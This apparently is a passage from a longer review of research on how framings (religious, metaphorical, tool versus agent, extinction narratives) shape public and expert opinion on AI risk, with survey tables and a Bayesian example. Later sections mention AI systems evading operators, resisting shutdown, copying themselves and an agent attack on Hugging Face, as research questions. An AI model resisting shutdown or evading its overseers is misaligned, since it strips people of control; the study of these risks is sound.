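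In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) looked for religious versions of these stories on Reddit. They searched six forums, including r/singularity and r/Christianity, for phrases such as "worship AI", "AI saviour" and "AGI prophecy", and collected 2,051 posts and comments. A language model extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual statements, and software merged similar ones into 29 groups, which the researchers labelled by hand. They describe four themes: prophecies of the end, hopes of salvation through mind uploading or abundance, daily use of chatbots that resembles prayer, and clashes with established religion. In one thread, Christians discussed whether fusing brains with AI could produce the Antichrist.

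Cheres and colleagues conclude that new belief systems are forming around AI, but their method made that conclusion almost inevitable. They searched for religious words and then told a model to pick out the religious points. They also counted phrases such as "I ask AI for life advice" as prayer and ritual, although asking for life advice isn't necessarily religious. Some of the posts are jokes, such as one from a user who stays polite to chatbots so that the AI revolution will spare him. The study shows that people do describe AI as a god, prophet, saviour or devil, but it gives no percentages, so it cannot show how many people do so or which description is most common.

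Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, give a better idea of the numbers. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they asked about 1,000 Americans a month, over 12 months of data collection, to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. Each monthly sample closely matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped them by meaning into 50 clusters, and the team discussed and combined these until 20 remained. Adding up some of the related clusters gives a rough picture:

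| Metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool, search engine, computer or library | 32% |
| Assistant, child, teacher or friend | 17% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Genie, god or character from folklore | 6% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

Only 141 people, about 1 percent, compared AI to a god. The low share for threatening metaphors is harder to interpret, because the question was about the best metaphor for "how AI works". Someone who expects AI to end the world could reasonably answer that it works like a search engine.

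The share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 percent over the period. Warmth, or how friendly the metaphors sounded, rose by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. Americans were apparently growing fonder of AI but less impressed by it, even as the models improved a great deal. However, software scored all these qualities from the wording, and some of its results were odd, such as classing "Shoddy thief" as a warm description.

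People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Age, gender, race and use of AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the choice of metaphor brought this to 15 percent, and adding scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness brought it to 21 percent. This does not show that metaphors create trust, since a man who has had good advice from a chatbot may both trust it and call it a friend because of that advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause, but still suggest that leaders should take care with metaphors because of their effect on users. That is a sensible precaution, but it would take an experiment to show that it works.

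### Are religious people more worried?

*God or the Machine?* (2026) measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the belief that AI is a threat among 411 religious Americans. In both countries, people who were more religious had more negative attitudes toward AI. The American survey also asked about the belief that humans are made in God's image and about aversion to "playing God". Its results suggest that moral objections to interfering with nature may be part of the reason.

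Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found a seemingly opposite pattern, in which Americans who were more religious were more open to moral advice from chatbots. They surveyed 695 Americans in March and September 2025, in two samples balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. They asked participants how religious they were, how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot. The main explanation was that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general, including from sources unrelated to religion or AI. They also saw chatbots as having more moral authority, which explained a smaller part of the pattern.

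The two results can both be right, because fearing AI is different from consulting it. A churchgoer may worry about what AI will do to her children's jobs and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive her brother. The samples also differed. The American part of *God or the Machine?* compared very religious people with less religious ones, whereas about a quarter of Zheng and colleagues' participants were atheists or agnostics. Neither study included a question about whether AI might cause human extinction, so neither shows that religion makes people more or less likely to accept the threat framing.

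Churches and their members can also differ over AI. In 2024 the website Catholic.com removed the clerical title from its AI "priest" within two days because of a public backlash, yet religious chatbots have found many users. The popes' warnings about treating AI as an oracle are therefore poor evidence of how Catholics use it.

Polls that break down worry about AI by religion need to account for other differences between religious and non-religious people. In the United States, religious people are older on average, and Black Americans are more religious than white Americans. Cheng and colleagues found that older people and Black participants trusted AI more, so a simple comparison could make religion look like a source of trust when age or race explains the difference. Education and politics can mislead in the same way, so pollsters should compare people who are similar in age, race, education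 and politics but differ in religion. They should also separate affiliation from attendance, because a Catholic who goes to Mass every week has heard far more of the Church's teaching than one who goes only at Christmas.

AI may also make people less religious. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about recent advances in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction. If that effect lasts outside the laboratory, AI may have made some of the people who are comfortable with it less religious. Religious people would then look more worried about AI by comparison.

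These problems would make it hard to measure how Leo XIV's encyclical affected public opinion. Catholics who read it were probably already interested in its subject, so comparing them with Catholics who didn't would exaggerate its effect. Pollsters could instead check whether Catholics' views changed more than non-Catholics' after its release in May 2026, using surveys of the same people from before and after, but none appears to have published such a comparison. Anyone who starts now will also have to separate the pope's influence from that of the attack on Hugging Face, which made the news less than two months after he presented the encyclical.

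### Does thinking about God make people accept AI's advice?

Karataş and Cutright (2023) ran eight experiments with 2,462 participants for *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. Some participants had to think about God, for instance by writing about him, and others thought about something else. All then considered recommendations from a human or an AI on matters such as films, food, investments and dental treatment. Those who had thought about God relied less on the human and were more willing to consider the AI's recommendations. According to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where Cutright teaches, this held even for the choice of a romantic partner. Karataş and Cutright suggest this happens because thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes.

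A year later, other researchers could not reproduce the effect. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five experiments that had been run online. FORRT's database of replications records this as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. In four of the five, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was between 0.00 and 0.03, and the fifth result was also indistinguishable from zero. A correlation of 0.03 means that thinking about God explains less than a thousandth of the variation in people's answers.

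In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) answered that the effect depends on whether participants properly follow the instruction to think about God and how they already feel about AI. Both conditions are plausible. Someone who writes two careless words about God, for example, has barely thought about him. But researchers who search a failed experiment for conditions under which it would have worked can often find some by chance. They would need to name those conditions in advance and run the experiment again. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the three remaining experiments, so the original finding could still be partly right. For now, the finding is weak evidence that religious thoughts make anyone more willing to take advice from AI.

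A Japanese study, *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, gave a similar writing task to 168 people and then to 120 Christians and followers of Shinto. Thinking about God made them feel smaller, but samples of that size cannot settle the dispute over AI. Researchers would need nearly 9,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.03, and an effect that small would matter little to a bank deciding how to present its investment advice.

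### Do stories of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the threat framing often say that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public weighs such risks, also cites a *Washington Post* piece from the following week that quoted critics who thought claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Researchers can measure whether such claims distract people, whereas the comparison with religion is about where the claims come from.

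Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 from Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

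The stories about existential risk had a small effect on belief in that risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised the average rating of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If distraction were at work, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time:

| Effect of existential-risk stories on ratings of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
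|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. It came from the second experiment and narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass an ordinary test by chance even if all 69 were false. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such fall. Of the six results, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly different from zero after the correction. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

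This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias. It is weaker evidence against a trade-off, because people who rate each danger separately can give them all high marks, while a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose which to discuss. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

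Many critics were talking about institutions rather than individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The review accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding about individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. Researchers cannot run a randomized experiment on governments, but they could compare how grants, staff and hearings changed in countries that took up extinction risk at different times. They would still have to rule out other causes of those changes.

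One popular version of the institutional argument is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and so diverts attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT impressed investors and alarmed researchers at the same time, so it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did bring in money, a richer company might still address present harms because they can damage its brand. These objections are fair, but they show only that the argument is unproven. A government could still, for example, neglect biased welfare software because its few AI specialists were all working on superintelligence.

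Imagining future harms can also make people notice more kinds of harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read stories about medical AI, people who also discussed the stories interactively, and a control group. In the control group, 79 percent of the harms people named were damage to health, loss of a service or invasion of privacy. The researchers measured the variety of answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. It rose from 2.33 in the control group to 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion, equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 of the 17 possible categories. Political harms came up only after discussion. Because the stories were about medical AI, the result does not show that extinction stories broaden people's thinking,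 but it does count against the assumption that speculation about the future must narrow it.

### Calling AI a tool or an agent

The framings in this debate often differ by a single word, and psychologists have long suspected that one word can change people's opinions. Cheng and colleagues cite a well-known set of experiments in which people who read that crime in a city was a "virus" favoured rehabilitation more than those who read that it was a "beast". Other researchers tried to reproduce the effect in 2014 and found that the metaphor made no difference, so the original result is not a safe basis for predictions about AI.

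Direct tests of AI framings have had mixed results. In 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues told readers about an AI that had produced a work of art, describing it as either a tool or an agent. The wording changed how readers divided responsibility for the work among the people involved. In 2024, Nanna Inie and colleagues gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some of which made the product sound like a thinking being. Overall, people were no more likely to trust products described this way.

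One possible explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. People deciding whether to trust a product can consider what it does, how reliable it sounds and what would happen if it failed, while people deciding whom to blame depend more on the description, because it identifies who acted. If so, wording would matter most for questions of blame, which are the theologians' main concern. A jury might blame the developer less if it hears that "the agent broke into the network" than if it hears that "the company's software broke into the network". This guess needs a direct test, and neither experiment asked about losing control of AI.

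### After the questionnaire

An experiment that measures opinion a few minutes after someone reads a headline cannot show whether the opinion lasts until an election. Research on other political subjects suggests that it often fades. In 2010 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported that when people hear competing messages some time apart, the most recent usually has the most influence, because the effect of the earlier ones has worn off. People hear conflicting messages about AI from films, employers, churches and chatbots. A difference of a quarter of a point between people who read five headlines and people who read none may be much smaller after a month of ordinary news.

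The effect could also be larger for someone who hears the same warning every Sunday from a pastor she trusts than for a stranger paid to read headlines. Hoes and Gilardi, Cheng and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Its members all spend time online and may be unusually comfortable with AI, even when they match the population in age and politics.

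Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication about extinction has not produced sustained public action on AI. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see how the story involves them. After testing different messages, they recommend talking about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since a reader can accept that AI might be catastrophic and still do nothing about it.

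A campaign concerned mainly with extinction could follow this advice, get people to act, and still do little to reduce that danger. As Entman pointed out, a frame also suggests a remedy. People who are angry about lost jobs may demand retraining or a tax on automation, and neither would stop a developer from releasing a system that evades its operators.

To find out whether framings change behaviour, researchers would have to contact the same people again weeks or months later, after they had heard opposing arguments, and record actions that require time or money. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but their case against distraction rests on ratings of concern. Even signing a petition takes only a few seconds, and a voter who signs and sincerely believes that AI might end humanity can still choose a candidate because of rents or petrol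 prices.

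## How framings affect what experts think about AI risk

The wording of a question affects experts' answers about AI as well as voters'. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098. The 56-year gap is odd because occupations are made up of tasks. AI Impacts does not know why it is so large, though it thinks the different definitions and wording contribute.

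If "task" and "occupation" can make that much difference, "tool" and "agent" might too.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Field took transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, had a language model extract the main objections to worrying about AI, and turned them into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give average ratings:

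| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
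| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

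People who expected future AIs to be tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that someone can always turn the machine off. Field calls this cluster "AI as controllable tool". In the other cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect AIs to develop drives and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. These beliefs were related to when, if ever, respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8.

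Field grouped answers that went together but did not sort the respondents into two camps, and much the same pattern would appear if respondents ranged along a single scale from relaxed to worried. Many respondents also had mixed views. Since 42 percent thought AGI too distant to worry about and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, at least 19 percent must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not need AGI, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen.

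Experts' average answers suggest that they differ more over whether people can control AI than over what AI is, although the names of the clusters suggest the opposite. Safety researchers and academics were only 0.36 points apart on whether drives will emerge, but 1.64 points apart on whether people can always turn AIs off. An expert can expect an AI to resist being turned off and still expect its operator to be able to turn it off.

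### Does learning about AI safety make experts worry?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research, rather than because they have considered it and disagree.

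This finding is based on very few people. About 23 percent of respondents, or roughly 25 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15 percent is about four people. Most of the safety researchers came from a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. All nine of the safety researchers' averages fit a group of seven (1.86 is 13 divided by 7, for instance). If there were seven, their average of 1.29 on turning AIs off means that none of them agreed. If all seven were also familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15 percent to about 22. A gap would remain, but it would be based on even fewer people.

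Field misstates one of the survey's most striking figures in the abstract, writing that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Because 63 percent had either never heard of it or heard only the name, at least 37 percent must have heard of it.

These correlations could not show whether reading about AI risk changes people's beliefs or whether their beliefs lead them to read about it, even with a much larger sample. People who can define transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, are more likely to believe in it, largely because it is mostly Catholics who learn the word. Similarly, someone who already fears AI may look for papers on instrumental convergence. Field's reasoning could also support the opposite conclusion. The most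 concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that people worry because they do not understand how the systems work.

An experiment could separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. Respondents each read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three texts warned of danger: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk, was the control. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

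This does not show that experts are immune to persuasion. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and groups that small would reliably reveal only a difference of about a full point on the scale. Measuring how each person's answers changed helps somewhat, but probably not enough to detect the quarter-point effect that Hoes and Gilardi found among thousands of members of the public. The texts also differed in argument, tone and author, and none presented AI as a mere tool, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the framing itself.

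### Newer surveys and what they ask

The results of larger surveys seem to conflict on how worried experts are. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, published in September 2026, the median researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10 percent. The median was 5 percent in its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). But when O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use, misuse and misinformation.

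Both results can be right. A smoker may accept that he has a substantial chance of dying of lung cancer and still say he worries most about the rent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but the answers do not show that researchers think extinction is unlikely. The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment separately. Adding these would bring the total to at most 12 percent, still a small minority.

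O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' question because it treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge and hides how uncertain they are. It also suggests extinction to respondents who might not have raised it themselves. Their own question has the opposite bias, since respondents can leave out a danger they consider serious but distant. A newspaper that reports only one of the results has therefore in effect chosen a framing.

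About half of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those who worried and those who wanted speed may not be the same people, but the result fits badly with Field's clusters, in which people who want AGI soon tend to see it as a tool. It fits better with the idea that the threat and salvation framings share a belief in very powerful AI.

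*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that if nothing changed, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. With practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Most of these fit the tool framing, because they don't require a machine with its own goals.

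Nearly all these answers predate the attack on Hugging Face. An exception is a small poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Playtech reports that nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development, which would make caution the majority view. Both figures may be accurate.

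Survey results also depend on who answers. About 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited took part, and those at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the danger at around 50 percent before hearing the speakers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are not typical, and people who answer a long survey about AI risk may not be either.

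### Where their arguments part

Surveys show how far apart experts are but not which step in their reasoning separates them. Koçak and colleagues looked for that step in podcast interviews by dividing each guest's argument into five kinds of premise: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

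Claims about cause and effect made up 29 percent of the premises but 40 percent of the root disagreements. For forecasts, the figures were 11 and 26 percent. Present facts made up 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the disagreements, and values also made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises. In arguments about AI companions, however, the guests often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

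Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy each chose a comparison that implies an answer to whether people could survive a mistake with AI. LeCun compared a personal AI assistant that blocks attempts at manipulation to a spam filter, which is useful even though it lets some spam through. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible and would be a failure if it only nearly worked. He also said that such control would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug.

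Koçak and colleagues describe the dispute over existential risk as "Design versus Emergence". Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate what it will do, while pessimists see a process that produces abilities and failures nobody foresaw. This is close to Field's division between tool and agent. The two studies used different methods and people, so their similar results make the division more credible.

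But the language models that did the analysis filled in premises the guests had left unstated, and about three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such premise. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of only thirty speakers. The guests may also have reached their views in some other way and found the causal arguments afterwards.

### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics did not know the arguments, time and discussion should bring them closer to people who worry. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested this in April and May 2023 by having 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts spend eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts (Rosenberg, Karger et al., *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

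The median sceptic began with a 0.10 percent estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12 percent. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics had little to do with that drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited growing attention from policymakers and the public. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours taking part. These results are evidence against Field's suggestion, although the groups were very small and most of the sceptics were general forecasters.

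Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Their estimates of the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years were fairly close, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

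Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the difference to the groups' starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to go extinct quickly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents.

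### How a comparison class sets the starting point

A comparison class is the set of past cases that someone uses to judge a new one. Nurses have a low risk of accidental death and motorcyclists have a high one, so an insurer who looked only at the job of a nurse who rides a motorcycle would charge her too little. AI also belongs to more than one class, and a framing makes one of them seem the natural choice. The obvious precedents for someone who thinks of AI as a tool are electricity and computers, neither of which caused human extinction, while for someone who thinks of it as an agent they are encounters between humans and other animals.

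A framing can also determine who has to prove their case. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many machine-learning researchers assume AI will turn out well until they see overwhelming evidence to the contrary, even though they have no firm belief that it will. That assumption is sensible for an ordinary tool, but less so for an unfamiliar agent that seeks control of something dangerous.

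Suppose an engineer compares AI to earlier technologies and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent. A biologist compares it to the arrival of more intelligent species and puts the chance at 20 percent. Both then see evidence that they agree is five times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, each should multiply their odds by five. The engineer's odds go from 1 to 999 to 5 to 999, or about 0.5 percent. The biologist's odds of 1 to 4 become 5 to 4, or about 56 percent.

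| | Engineer | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.1% | 20% |
| After one alarming piece of evidence | 0.5% | 56% |
| After four | 38% | 99% |
| After one reassuring piece of evidence instead | 0.02% | 5% |

Neither the biologist nor the engineer has made a mistake or ignored the evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to 55. The biologist suspects that the engineer hardly noticed what happened, while the engineer suspects that the biologist panicked over one event.

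The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it is doubtful real people start from the same probabilities. The engineer and the biologist start from different ones, so they can know each other's estimates, respect each other's reasoning and still disagree.

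The example generously assumes that they agree on how strong the evidence is. If the engineer sees the attack on Hugging Face as a badly configured test, which would be just as likely whether or not AI threatens humanity, her estimate should stay at 0.1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that forecasters also disagreed about what it meant when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public. Some took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and governments would soon restrict AI. Others thought that if companies restrained themselves, governments would have less need to act.

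### What each expert would tell a government

On some policies the two estimates lead to opposite advice. Suppose that a two-year delay would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. That is 0.05 percentage points for the engineer, who puts the risk at 0.5 percent, and 5.6 points for the biologist. Suppose also that only people now alive count and that AI would end death as soon as it arrived. The delay would then have to remove about 1.5 points of risk to be worthwhile, so the engineer opposes it and the biologist supports it. Each would have given the same advice before the new evidence, when the reductions were 0.01 and 2 points.

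The engineer and the biologist can agree on cheaper measures. A $100 billion safety programme that cut the risk by a tenth would cost about $25,000 per life saved if the engineer's estimate is right and a little over $200 if the biologist's is. Both figures are far below the value American regulators typically put on preventing one death. One participant in the eight-week debate thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high".

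That goes too far, because some precautions are justified at 25 percent but not at 1 percent. But governments can still fund research and require tests without deciding which comparison class is right. They have to decide only when a measure would be very expensive, or would itself put lives at risk by delaying useful AI.

### What evidence would bring them together?

Enough evidence would overcome almost any starting estimate. After six independent pieces of alarming evidence like the one in the example, the engineer would be at 94 percent and the biologist close to certainty. Six reports about one attack would not have this effect, because they are not independent. Reassuring evidence would bring the estimates together faster, since a single piece reduces the gap to about five percentage points.

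Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which discoveries by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them. The concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding. On average, the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. The attack on Hugging Face does not settle the question, because it gave little evidence of whether the agents would resist being stopped.

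Meanwhile, some people who were already worried have become more so. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Someone who starts with the biologist's estimate should respond to alarming evidence this way, so his growing concern gives the engineer little new reason to change her mind.

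A more useful approach is to look for results that the two comparisons predict differently. If AI is like earlier technologies, serious failures should become rarer per hour of use as engineers learn from them, as crashes did in aviation. If it is more like a rival species, safeguards that worked on one generation of systems should fail more often on the next. The engineer and the biologist could write down how likely they think each result is before anyone tests the next generation. A good safety record would still be limited evidence for the engineer's view, because a system might behave well only until it gained power.

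Researchers could also test some of the steps that supposedly lead from AI to human extinction, though nobody can run an experiment on extinction itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Nate Soares told Scripps News that an AI might make new life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, so an attempt would more likely fail. Researchers could have an AI try to make a harmless microbe in such a laboratory and count how often it needed human help. Soares and Xing could say beforehand what result each expects.
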